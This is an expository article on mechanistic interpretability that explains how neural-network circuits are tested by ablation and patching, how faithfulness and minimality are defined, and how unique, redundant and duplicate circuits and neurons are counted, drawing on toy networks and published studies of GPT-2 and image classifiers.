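# Defining and detecting unique and redundant circuits in neural networks

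## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers propose is responsible for a given behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a trained network does by the computations inside it. Engineers decide how a network learns but not what procedure it ends up with, so researchers have to work out the procedure afterwards, and they often describe it as a circuit. Even after they find one, another part of the same network might produce the behaviour equally well (the issue of uniqueness), and several neurons might be doing the same work (the issue of redundancy).

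### The network as a graph

A network is a graph, a set of nodes with directed edges between them. In the simplest kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each node is a neuron. It multiplies the outputs of the neurons before it by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result for a particular input is the neuron's activation. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have so many neurons that researchers usually use bigger nodes: attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and later components take that total as their input, so almost any component can affect almost any later one. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model with 12 layers of 12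 heads, has about 32,500 edges in the graph that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches.

A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges, with at least one path from input to output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a small made-up example. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The completion depends only on this circuit, whose edges run from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, from "Peace" to the neuron, and from the neuron to the output.

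Real circuits are more complicated. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known one, which GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper calls this task indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others, called name movers, copy the remaining name to the output.

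### Running a circuit by itself

To test a circuit, an experimenter switches off everything outside it and compares what is left with the full network. In very small networks, the experimenter can delete the other parts entirely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) deletes every node and edge outside the circuit and runs the remainder as a separate network. Otherwise, the experimenter has to choose a value for the missing parts, and there are four common choices.

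Zero ablation sets the outputs of the ablated parts to zero, which amounts to deleting them. But a part may never output zero in normal use, and later nodes may rely on its average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Chen and colleagues still prefer it because the rest of the network then can't pass the circuit any information that helps it. They call a circuit that passes this harder test a "sheaf".

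Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is half the task.

Resample ablation replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input, drawn at random, and averages the effect over many draws. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) stresses that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts an average activation. The two methods can give different results because the network is nonlinear. Both keep the network nearer to its usual range than inserting zeros does, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), and neither deletes all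 the information in a part.

In patching, the experimenter chooses the input that supplies the replacement activations. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. This test does not detect components that only register that the text is in English or concerns a location, because they play the same role in both prompts.

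Test results also depend on whether the experimenter intervenes on nodes or edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) explains that overwriting a node changes what every later node receives from it, while overwriting an edge changes what only one later node receives. For running a circuit alone, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes keeping only the chosen edges from keeping every edge that leaves a chosen node. Keeping every such edge includes many connections that nobody selected and can make a circuit look better than it is.

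### Scoring the result

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full network's. The plainest measure is circuit error, which Méloux and colleagues define as the share of inputs on which the two disagree:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs tested)

A circuit that agrees with the network on three of the four possible inputs to a two-bit function has an error of 0.25. The error measures disagreement with the network rather than with the correct answer, so a faithful circuit should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

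Circuit error doesn't measure differences in confidence. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the circuit gives 0.6 and 0.4. Both rank "Mary" first, so the error is zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence captures the difference. It is the sum over possible outputs of p × log(p/q), where p is the network's probability and q the circuit's, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In this example it is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). Wang and colleagues used a third measure, the gap between the raw scores, or logits, of the two names. The gap averaged 3.56 in the full model and 87% of that in their circuit.

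The experimenter has to decide whether 87% is enough. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes this decision explicit by treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no test with a set threshold. A circuit that passes is a working circuit only for that threshold and for the inputs and replacement values used in the test. In the paper's experiments on image models, tiny changes to the input broke the agreement between the full model and circuits that earlier methods had checked only on samples.

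### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when run alone, and necessary if removing it from the network impairs the behaviour. Removing any large piece of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, also remove a random set of parts from outside the circuit, matched in number and type, and count only the extra damage caused by removing the circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

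Experimenters test whether a single component is sufficient or necessary by patching in opposite directions. Copying its activation from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the normal one tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree when components are redundant. Suppose a node C switches on when either A or B does. Corrupting A alone in the normal run changes nothing, because B still switches C on, but restoring A alone in the corrupted run switches C back on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same pattern in an idealised model where several components each carry enough signal to flip an output. Patching any one of them flips the output, but ablating any one does not.

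"Sufficient to restore" is also a weaker claim than "sufficient alone". In the Nobel example, patching in the neuron's normal activation restores "Prize", but only because that activation was computed using the head's output. The neuron could not compute that activation with the head knocked out.

A circuit can contain unnecessary nodes even when removing any single node would break it. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network that has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six nodes. Node v1 carries x2, v2 and v3 both carry x1, v4 and v5 both carry x1 XOR x2 (1 when the bits differ), and v6 is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x2 because the pairs cancel. The circuit {v1, v2, v3} also computes x2, and removing any one of its nodes breaks it. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which computes x2 alone. A search that removes nodes one at a time until no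 single node can be removed can therefore stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary.

A working circuit is minimal if none of its proper subsets works. The pair {v2, v4} is minimal even though {v1} is smaller. This six-node network has five minimal circuits: {v1} and the four pairs that combine either v2 or v3 with either v4 or v5.

### Shared neurons and automated search

Neurons make awkward nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a feature (roughly, a concept the network represents) can be a direction in the space of a whole layer's activations rather than a single neuron. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, but they can represent three features at 120 degrees to one another if the network can tolerate some interference, since each feature at full strength then registers as −0.5 on the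 other two. Large layers can hold far more features than neurons, at angles close to 90 degrees. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that neurons can take on several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, removing one neuron may disturb several behaviours, and two circuits that share a neuron may use it for different things.

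Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, but most later work automates the choice of edges. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backwards from the output, patching one edge at a time and dropping it if the score changes by less than a set threshold. This requires a separate run of the network for every edge tested, and the result depends on the threshold and the order of testing. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges together. For each edge, it multiplies the difference in activation between a normal and a corrupted input by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with that activation. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph, but the linear approximation can miss interactions between edges. Learned-mask methods such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP put an adjustable switch on every edge and use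 gradient descent to turn off as many as possible while preserving the behaviour. The resulting circuits tend to be sparser, but they vary with training settings and chance. Researchers typically use each of these methods to produce a single circuit, and a single run doesn't show whether another exists.

### "The" circuit, and three things called redundancy

Researchers nonetheless write about "the" circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues collected examples, such as "the curve circuit" and "discover the circuit", and note that uniqueness is an unstated assumption in all of the papers. Chen and colleagues give the name Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis to the assumption that each function has one, or nearly one, internal mechanism. They argue that benchmarks rely on this assumption when they score a method on how well it recovers a circuit planted in advance, or reward the smallest circuit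 that works. If the assumption is false, several incompatible explanations can pass the tests above, with no way to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability, and both groups report networks where it happens.

Part of the difficulty in discussing such results is that "redundancy" covers three different situations.

Duplicate neurons respond in the same way on the inputs considered. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) counts two neurons as identical when their activation signatures match on every sample, while *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) accepts near-duplicates and merges them into one neuron. A duplicate neuron can't always be removed safely. If the output depends on the sum of two identical neurons' activations, removing either neuron may break it.

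A network has several working circuits when different subsets of it can each perform the whole task. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two separate circuits in parallel and combines their outputs with an OR. Each circuit is perfectly faithful on its own, but an account that mentions only one is incomplete. No neuron in one circuit has to be similar to any neuron in the other.

Backups take over mainly after another component has failed. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun copying the name. They identified the eight strongest of these backup heads and guessed that they arose from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Compensation is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the "hydra effect", the general name for this kind of self-repair, in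 which about 70% of the lost effect was restored.

Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are not backups, because backups become active only after damage, while their circuits are part of normal operation. This distinction is hard to test experimentally, because running a circuit alone means ablating everything outside it, which could activate a backup inside the circuit. Showing that a circuit works in isolation therefore does not prove that the intact network uses it.

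These distinctions matter when someone wants to remove a behaviour from a model. Removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small, in the belief that they were the mechanism, would have left the model almost as good at the task as before. Similarly, a dangerous behaviour with a second working circuit would survive the removal of the first, and a monitor that tracked only the first could miss it. Removing a circuit can also impair other tasks. Li and Subramani tested six tasks in five language models, with circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. With one of their two discovery methods, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

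## Choosing what "unique" and "redundant" will mean

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a network and still disagree about whether its circuit is unique, because the answer depends on the test a circuit has to pass, which circuits are candidates, and when two circuits count as the same one. Papers often leave at least one of these unstated. For instance, the abstract of *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that simpler tasks reduce networks to "one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits", but doesn't define "redundant". A network can have one pathway and many circuits without contradiction, as an example with two neurons shows.

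### Two identical neurons

The network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons, a and b, that each copy the input. The network adds their outputs and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds 0.5. Every subset of the two neurons is a candidate circuit. We test each candidate by zero ablation, which sets the outputs of all neurons outside the subset to 0. A circuit works if it matches the full network on both inputs.

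When the input is 0, every subset gives a sum of 0 and the correct answer, "no". When the input is 1, {a} gives 1, {b} gives 1 and {a, b} gives 2, all above 0.5, while the empty subset gives 0 and the wrong answer. So there are three working circuits. Only {a} and {b} are minimal, because {a, b} contains both. If we merge the duplicates into one neuron with twice the outgoing weight, the network behaves as before but has only one working circuit. Before the merger, "one pathway, several redundant circuits" would be a fair description of the network.

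If the threshold is raised to 1.5, one neuron's contribution of 1 is not enough, so {a, b} is the only circuit that works. The neurons are still duplicates, and comparing their activations would give the same result as before.

Adding an unused neuron, c, with an outgoing weight of zero doubles the number of working circuits at either threshold, because every working circuit still works with c included. The number of minimal circuits stays the same, because any working circuit that contains c also contains a smaller one without it. In general, k unused parts multiply the number of working circuits by 2^k, so ten of them turn 3 circuits into 3,072. "Unused" must mean that the part makes no difference in any subset, so this rule doesn't cover backups.

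The counts also change with the choice of parts. Suppose the candidates are subsets of edges instead. The original network has four edges, one into and one out of each neuron. At the lower threshold, a subset works if it includes at least one complete path, and seven of the sixteen subsets do.

Changing the ablation can reverse which of the two networks has neurons that work alone. Suppose 60% of the inputs are 1s and the experimenter uses mean ablation, so that an ablated neuron always contributes 0.6. At threshold 0.5, that 0.6 is enough to produce "yes" even when the input is 0, so neither neuron works alone. At threshold 1.5, each neuron now works alone, because the added 0.6 lifts the total above the threshold when the input is 1.

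| What the experimenter counts | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Working circuits | 3 | 1 |
| Minimal circuits | 2 | 1 |
| Working circuits after merging duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Working circuits with one unused neuron added | 6 | 2 |
| Minimal circuits with one unused neuron added | 2 | 1 |
| Working circuits made of edges | 7 | 1 |
| Working circuits under mean ablation, 60% of inputs being 1 | 1 | 3 |

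### The test and the candidates

Published studies differ in the same ways. Chen and colleagues call a circuit ε-faithful if

accuracy of the circuit ≥ accuracy of the full network − ε

where ε is the tolerance. This is looser than the circuit error of Méloux and colleagues, because it compares scores instead of answers. If a network and a circuit are each right on 90% of inputs but wrong on different ones, they disagree on 20% of inputs, and the circuit still passes with ε = 0.

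An average also doesn't show which prompts a circuit fails on. With ε = 0.01, a circuit could fail on every prompt of some type that makes up 1% of the task. So a circuit that is faithful on a task, as measured by accuracy, may not be faithful within the same tolerance on every subset of its prompts, although Chen and colleagues write that it is. The choice of inputs matters even when the test requires exact agreement, since narrowing the inputs can add working circuits but never remove any. For example, a circuit that handles one sentence template but fails on another works if the inputs include only the first.

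Researchers usually choose the tolerance by judgement. Bayat Makou and colleagues had no reference circuit for their task, so they tried eleven thresholds for the search method ACDC and picked one per model by weighing circuit size against faithfulness. Using the next threshold up or down changed the circuit's size by a factor of roughly two to three. Two laboratories could easily choose thresholds that far apart and publish different circuits for the same behaviour.

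The number of candidate circuits depends on how researchers draw the graph, and it doesn't necessarily grow with the model. Pythia-410m, one of the open language models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, has 80,581 edges in their graph. Pythia-1b has more than twice as many parameters but fewer layers and heads, and only 10,009 edges. The smaller model therefore has 2^80,581 edge subsets and the larger has 2^10,009, so raw counts of working circuits would hardly be comparable. Their method also makes one decision per edge for all positions in the text, so two mechanisms that use the same edges at different words count as one candidate, and no search over that graph could separate them.

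### How different two circuits have to be

The most permissive definition of non-uniqueness, stated formally by Chen and colleagues, requires only two different circuits within tolerance ε. Almost every network is non-unique under this definition, because the full network is always within tolerance and any smaller working circuit is a second one. Uniqueness would require that no circuit smaller than the full network works. Limiting the size of candidate circuits excludes the full network but still allows circuits padded with a few unused parts.

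The same paper defines "strong" non-uniqueness, which also requires the two circuits' overlap (IoU, the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them) to be at most some value τ much smaller than 1. The definition doesn't fix τ, and a sensible value depends on the size of the circuits. Two circuits that each keep 60% of a network's edges must have an IoU of at least 0.2, whereas two random selections of 4% of the edges have an expected IoU of about 0.02.

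Padding can also produce low overlap, though less easily. Suppose a network has one minimal circuit of two neurons, plus eighteen unused neurons. We can build two circuits that each contain the essential pair and a different nine of the unused neurons. They share 2 neurons out of 20, an overlap of 10%, but the same pair performs the whole computation in both. Something like this may happen in GPT-2 small. Using a penalty on overlap, Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for indirect object identification. Of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one of these circuits, only 11 appear in all 20, but those 11 edges alone give the right name more than 90% of the time.

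Padding can't create disjoint circuits, which share no components. Every working circuit contains a minimal one, so two disjoint working circuits contain two disjoint minimal circuits. But disjointness is a strict requirement. Two routes that share only one early neuron are not disjoint, so a researcher using this definition would have to report no second circuit.

Counting minimal circuits avoids both problems. A network has exactly one minimal circuit if and only if some working circuit is contained in every other working circuit. No smaller circuit then works, and every other working circuit is this one plus components it doesn't need. Otherwise, there are at least two minimal circuits, and each has a necessary component that the other lacks. In the two-neuron network, {a} and {b} are both minimal circuits at threshold 0.5, but there is only one minimal circuit at 1.5.

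"Minimal" itself comes in several strengths, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four of them. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part whose removal breaks it. In a locally minimal circuit, removing any single part breaks it. In a subset-minimal circuit, removing any group of parts breaks it, and this is the sense that "minimal" has here. A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts of any working circuit. Their six-node XOR network, in which {v1} and four pairs of nodes are the minimal circuits, gives a different number almost every time. It has 16 working circuits, all of them quasi-minimal. Eight are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and one is cardinally minimal. (One node always outputs 0, which is why the 16 is twice the eight.)

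So a search for the smallest circuit in that network has one answer, {v1}. A search that starts from the full network and removes nodes one at a time can drop only the node that always outputs 0, so its one answer is the circuit made of the other five. A circuit's small size is a decent reason to prefer it as a description, but it is not evidence that the network relies on that circuit more than on the others.

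### When two circuits count as one

In the two-neuron network, swapping the names a and b changes nothing, because the neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights. One could therefore count {a} and {b} as the same circuit. Under this rule, two circuits are different only if no relabelling that leaves the network unchanged turns one into the other. The network with threshold 0.5 then has two working circuits, a single neuron and the pair, and only the single neuron is minimal. Merging the duplicate neurons would also remove the pair as a separate option.

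Exact symmetries of this kind are easy to build but unlikely to survive training, so researchers studying trained networks have to look for less exact signs. Chen and colleagues compare how many edges two circuits have in each layer. Relabelling the heads within a layer cannot change these counts, so when the counts differ sharply, as they did for pairs of their circuits, the circuits differ in more than how their heads are labelled.

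A broader rule treats circuits as the same if they do the same thing. Any two circuits that exactly reproduce a behaviour give the same outputs on the inputs tested, so if the rule compared only those outputs, every behaviour would have a unique circuit by definition. The rule must also compare something else, such as the circuits' outputs on new inputs or their internal activations.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied models that had to copy a word from an earlier point in a meaningless sequence. They extracted separate circuits for sequences of rare words and sequences of common words. The circuits had different edges, but when the researchers ran each circuit on the other kinds of sequence and swapped internal activations between runs, they found no reliable sign that the circuits computed different things. They concluded that the search method had been sampling from an "equivalence class",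 a set of circuits that are interchangeable for this task.

Their title refers to many circuits and one mechanism, while Chen and colleagues describe their own circuits as competing mechanisms. Jingcheng Niu co-authored both papers. The papers differ in their experiments and in how they count mechanisms, and much of the apparent disagreement seems to come from the counting. If circuits with different edges count as different mechanisms, a collection of circuits will contain many mechanisms, but it may contain only one if interchangeable circuits count as the same mechanism.

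Other work applies equivalence to different comparisons. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, formalises it to ask whether a model uses a consistent circuit across different inputs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two models share an interpretation. Both questions differ from whether one model contains two circuits for the same task. For example, a model could use a single circuit consistently and still contain an unused alternative.

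### Four things that might be unique

So far the candidates have been circuits, but a full explanation also includes an account of what the circuit does. Méloux and colleagues borrow the statistical idea of identifiability, which concerns whether the data and assumptions fix a single answer, and apply it to two ways of building explanations. One way starts by finding a circuit and then interprets it. The other starts from a proposed algorithm and then looks for it in the network. Each way has two steps that might have more than one acceptable result, which gives four questions:

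- Is there only one circuit that reproduces the behaviour?
- Given a circuit, is there only one interpretation of what its parts compute?
- Is there only one algorithm that matches the network's internal causes and effects?
- Given an algorithm, is there only one location for it in the network?

A circuit can be unique even when its interpretation is not. Suppose a circuit's hidden neuron is active unless both inputs are 1. The neuron computes NAND (not both) if "active" stands for true, and AND if "inactive" stands for true. Whether these are two interpretations or two notations for one depends on when we count two logic gates as the same, a choice that also arises for neurons.

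The two-neuron network has an ambiguity that is harder to explain as a difference in notation. On ordinary inputs, a and b always agree, so "a OR b" and "a AND b" both describe the network's output perfectly. The two formulas differ only when someone sets the neurons to different values. With a at 1 and b at 0, the network with threshold 0.5 outputs "yes", as OR would, and the network with threshold 1.5 outputs "no", as AND would.

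Researchers test a proposed algorithm and location with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input, replace the activations at the proposed location with those from a source input, and make the same change to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm then give the same output. Méloux and colleagues trained miniature networks on XOR and related functions, listed every candidate, and found more than one acceptable result at every stage of both strategies.

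### Redundancy and degeneracy

Biologists have two words for what interpretability researchers tend to call redundancy. Redundancy in the strict sense means that parts have the same structure and the same function. Degeneracy means that parts with different structures can perform the same function, a usage that Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally made standard in a 2001 review. The genetic code is degenerate, for example, because six different codons specify the amino acid leucine.

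Whitacre's *Degeneracy* (2010) gives pacemaker cells as an example of redundancy, since many similar units generate the rhythm of a heartbeat or of a swimming jellyfish. It describes redundancy as protecting against only a narrow range of disturbances, and degenerate parts as having functions that only partly overlap. Attention heads in a neural network could also partly overlap. In indirect object identification, one head might raise the score of the name that appears once, while another lowers the score of the name that appears twice. Either would put "Mary" ahead of "John". On a sentence with no repeated name, the first head would still act but the second would not, so a test that used only sentences with a repeated name would make the two heads look equivalent.

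In 1999, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman used information theory to turn both ideas into measurements. They defined redundancy as the sum of the information that each part carries about the output, minus the information that all the parts carry together. In the two-neuron network, with 0 and 1 equally common, each neuron carries one bit about the answer and the pair together also carries one bit, so the redundancy on ordinary inputs is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. It is 1 bit at both thresholds, although only one of the networks still works after losing a neuron. Tononi and his colleagues measured information while injecting noise into the parts, and this example suggests a reason to disturb a system instead of only observing it.

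In interpretability research, Bayat Makou and colleagues borrow the term "degeneracy" from biology, citing Edelman and Gally. They use "circuit degeneracy" to mean that circuits with different structures are interchangeable, and they distinguish it from the hydra effect.

"Degeneracy" has another meaning in machine learning. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) calls a network degenerate when many different choices of parameters would implement the same function. For example, an attention head uses two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. If the matrices were single numbers, 2 and 3 would give the same output as 1 and 6. This kind of degeneracy concerns the range of possible networks, so a network can be degenerate while containing only one working circuit. The two-neuron network with threshold 1.5 is such a case, because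 doubling its outgoing weights and its threshold leaves every answer the same.

### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could respond to their results by adopting stricter criteria, no longer expecting uniqueness, or accepting that several valid theories may coexist, as they do in some other sciences.

The case against expecting uniqueness is pragmatic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and aims. Someone who wants to make crude interventions needs less detail than someone who wants guarantees about performance. The pragmatic view seems right for plain prediction. The circuit {a} predicts the two-neuron network's answers perfectly at threshold 0.5, and the existence of {b} doesn't make those predictions less accurate.

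Control is less simple. Méloux and colleagues say that it may not require uniqueness, and one can control a system that has several mechanisms, but one has to know about them. Otherwise the behaviour may survive a removal, as it did when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. The pragmatic argument shows that the circuit needn't be unique, but not that knowing one circuit is enough.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and questions the assumption that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts, which it calls the "One True Decomposition". The paper points out that biologists and neuroscientists describe mechanisms at several levels, none of which is more real than the others. It favours explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding often requires several models that serve different aims.

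That is persuasive for descriptions at different levels, since a description of a heart in terms of cells and one in terms of chambers can both be true. But most of the trouble with circuits arises within a level. "The network computes a OR b" and "the network computes a AND b" can't both be true of the same two neurons, because they imply opposite results when one neuron fails. "a does the job" and "b does the job" are compatible if each means only that the neuron is sufficient. If each means that the behaviour depends on that neuron and no other, they conflict, and at threshold 0.5 both are false.

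This is roughly why Méloux and colleagues think non-identifiability becomes a problem when interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. Someone who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what would happen if part of it changed, but explanations that pass the same tests can lead to different predictions.

Stricter criteria can remove some of the rivals. Causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions, requires an explanation to match the intact network under intervention, while a circuit test only requires a match with everything else switched off. For example, the algorithm "store the input in a variable, then output the variable" could have its variable located in neuron a. At threshold 0.5, copying a's activation from the source run into the base run gives the predicted answer for three of the four pairs of base and source inputs. It fails when the base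 is 1 and the source is 0, because b is still on and the network still outputs "yes". The accuracy is 75% for a, and the same for b. If the variable is located in the pair {a, b}, the accuracy is 100%. All three accuracies are the same at threshold 1.5, though a different pair of inputs fails for the single neurons.

The stricter test reduces three working circuits to one location. The algorithm "a OR b" also passes in full at threshold 0.5, but it is a compatible, more detailed version of the same account, which is the kind of plurality pluralists have in mind. The test still doesn't exclude unused parts, since {a, b, c} also scores 100%, so we also need to require minimality. Stricter criteria don't always leave a single answer either, as Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations of their small networks even with strict causal alignment.

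### Matching the definition to the purpose

Any working circuit is enough to predict a network's behavior on familiar inputs, whether or not it is unique. Uniqueness matters for unfamiliar inputs, because two circuits that agree on every tested input may differ there. The criterion for redundancy should then be whether the circuits are interchangeable on new inputs, and their overlap in edges is weak evidence of that.

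Someone who wants to remove a behaviour should count minimal circuits. Removing at least one part from every minimal circuit guarantees that the behaviour fails, because any remainder that still worked would contain a minimal circuit. This may remove more than necessary. In the six-node XOR network, removing v2 alone spoils the output even though the minimal circuit {v1} is untouched. The guarantee holds only for the ablation and tolerance used to find the circuits.

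Disjoint circuits are the most informative for questions about damage, because no single fault can hit two of them. It is still worth checking that the full network survives the fault, since the remaining parts can interfere with one another. Comparisons between networks of different sizes also call for minimal circuits, because a larger network is likely to have more parts that a task doesn't use, and each unused part doubles the count of all working circuits.

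A claim about how the network performs the task needs the strictest standard, which is a match under interventions on the intact network, with relabelled versions counted once. Compression needs the least strict standard, because an engineer can merge two duplicate neurons and add their outgoing weights without knowing which circuits they belong to. This works at thresholds of both 0.5 and 1.5.

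## Finding neurons that duplicate one another

The most direct way to look for redundancy is to compare neurons with one another. This doesn't require running a circuit in isolation, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of ablation. In one simple kind of network, the comparison can be exact because the weights alone determine whether the network has more neurons than it needs.

### Exact duplicates

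This network has one input, x, and a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron applies tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and the network outputs

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂) + …

Each neuron has an incoming weight b, a bias c (a constant added to its input) and an outgoing weight a, and d is the bias of the output. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, calls such a network reducible if it meets at least one of four conditions:

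- A neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so it never affects the output.
- A neuron has an incoming weight of zero, so its activation is constant.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias.
- Two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal but opposite in sign.

In each case one neuron can go, provided the remaining weights change to make up for it. A constant neuron's contribution moves into the output bias. Two equal neurons merge into one that has the sum of their outgoing weights. Opposite neurons merge too, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, suppose two neurons contribute

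3 tanh(2x + 1) + 5 tanh(−2x − 1)

The second term equals −5 tanh(2x + 1), so the pair contributes −2 tanh(2x + 1). A single neuron with an outgoing weight of −2 can therefore replace both neurons.

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this list is complete. A network of this kind can compute the same function with fewer hidden neurons if and only if it is reducible. A tanh neuron therefore can't be a weighted sum of several others, plus a constant, unless the network already contains a constant neuron or a matching pair, so there is no need to compare more than two neurons at a time.

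The first three conditions apply to feed-forward layers in any architecture, but the list is not complete for all of them. Many networks use ReLU, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take four ReLU neurons that receive x, −x, x + 1 and −x − 1. For every value of x,

ReLU(x + 1) = ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1

so the other three neurons and a bias can replace the neuron that receives x + 1, even though no two of the four are alike.

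Exact duplicates are also rare. A network with randomly chosen weights has zero probability of being reducible. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it may produce networks that are close to reducible. Farrugia-Roberts notes, however, that detecting this closeness precisely is computationally intractable. In practice, researchers compare activations instead of weights and accept an approximate match.

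### Correlated activations

Researchers usually measure duplication with the Pearson correlation, r, between two neurons' activations over a set of inputs. It is 1 or −1 when one activation is a multiple of the other plus a constant, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. They pick a threshold and count two neurons as duplicates if the absolute value of r exceeds it.

The square of r is the share of one neuron's variance that the other can predict. A threshold of 0.9 therefore allows up to 19% of the variance to be unexplained, and a threshold of 0.5 allows up to 75%.

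The result also depends on the inputs. If x is only ever 0 or 1, any two non-constant tanh neurons have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, whatever their weights, because a straight line can always be drawn through two points. With a third value of x, the correlation usually falls strictly between −1 and 1.

Pairwise correlation can also miss a function that is spread over several neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the activations of ten others, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The ten neurons together predict it exactly, but its correlation with each of them is only 1/√10, or about 0.32. Principal component analysis (PCA) catches such cases by finding how many independent directions are needed to reconstruct a layer's activations to a given accuracy. In this example, the eleven neurons need only ten directions. PCA doesn't identify a surplus neuron, and here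 any of the eleven could be called surplus, since the other ten determine its activation.

### Surplus neurons in wide networks

In *Removable and/or Repeated Units Emerge in Overparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Casper, Boix and colleagues used correlation to study why widening an image classifier rarely makes it less accurate. They looked for removable neurons, which can be dropped without significantly changing the output, and repeated neurons, whose activations correlate strongly with another neuron's. In the final version, *Frivolous Units* (2021), they call the two kinds prunable and redundant, and measure redundancy with PCA.

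A neuron can be removable or repeated without being both. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has activation u and an outgoing weight of 1. Adding an unrelated neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 gives the network a removable neuron that doesn't repeat another. Adding an exact copy instead, and setting the two outgoing weights to 100.5 and −99.5, gives it two repeated neurons. Together they still contribute u, but removing one leaves either 100.5u or −99.5u, so neither is removable on its own, as in the two-neuron network with the higher threshold.

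The experiments covered several standard architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and Inception), mostly at widths from a quarter to four times the usual. To measure removability, the researchers disabled randomly chosen neurons and recorded the share of test images whose predicted label stayed the same. To measure repetition, they counted, for each neuron, the others in the same layer whose correlation with it exceeded 0.5 in absolute value. They chose this low threshold so that trends would be visible in every network, but as a result many of the "repeated" neurons were far from duplicates.

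At least one of the two measures, removability and repetition, rose with width in every deep network tested. Both rose in ResNet18, while in Inception-v3 removability rose and repetition fell. In two sets of AlexNets that differed only in the scale of their initial random weights, mainly removability rose in one set and mainly repetition in the other. The only network in which neither measure rose had a single hidden layer, large initial weights and 10,000-dimensional random inputs. Networks trained on randomly labelled images also developed surplus neurons, so surplus neurons aren't evidence that a network has learned anything general.

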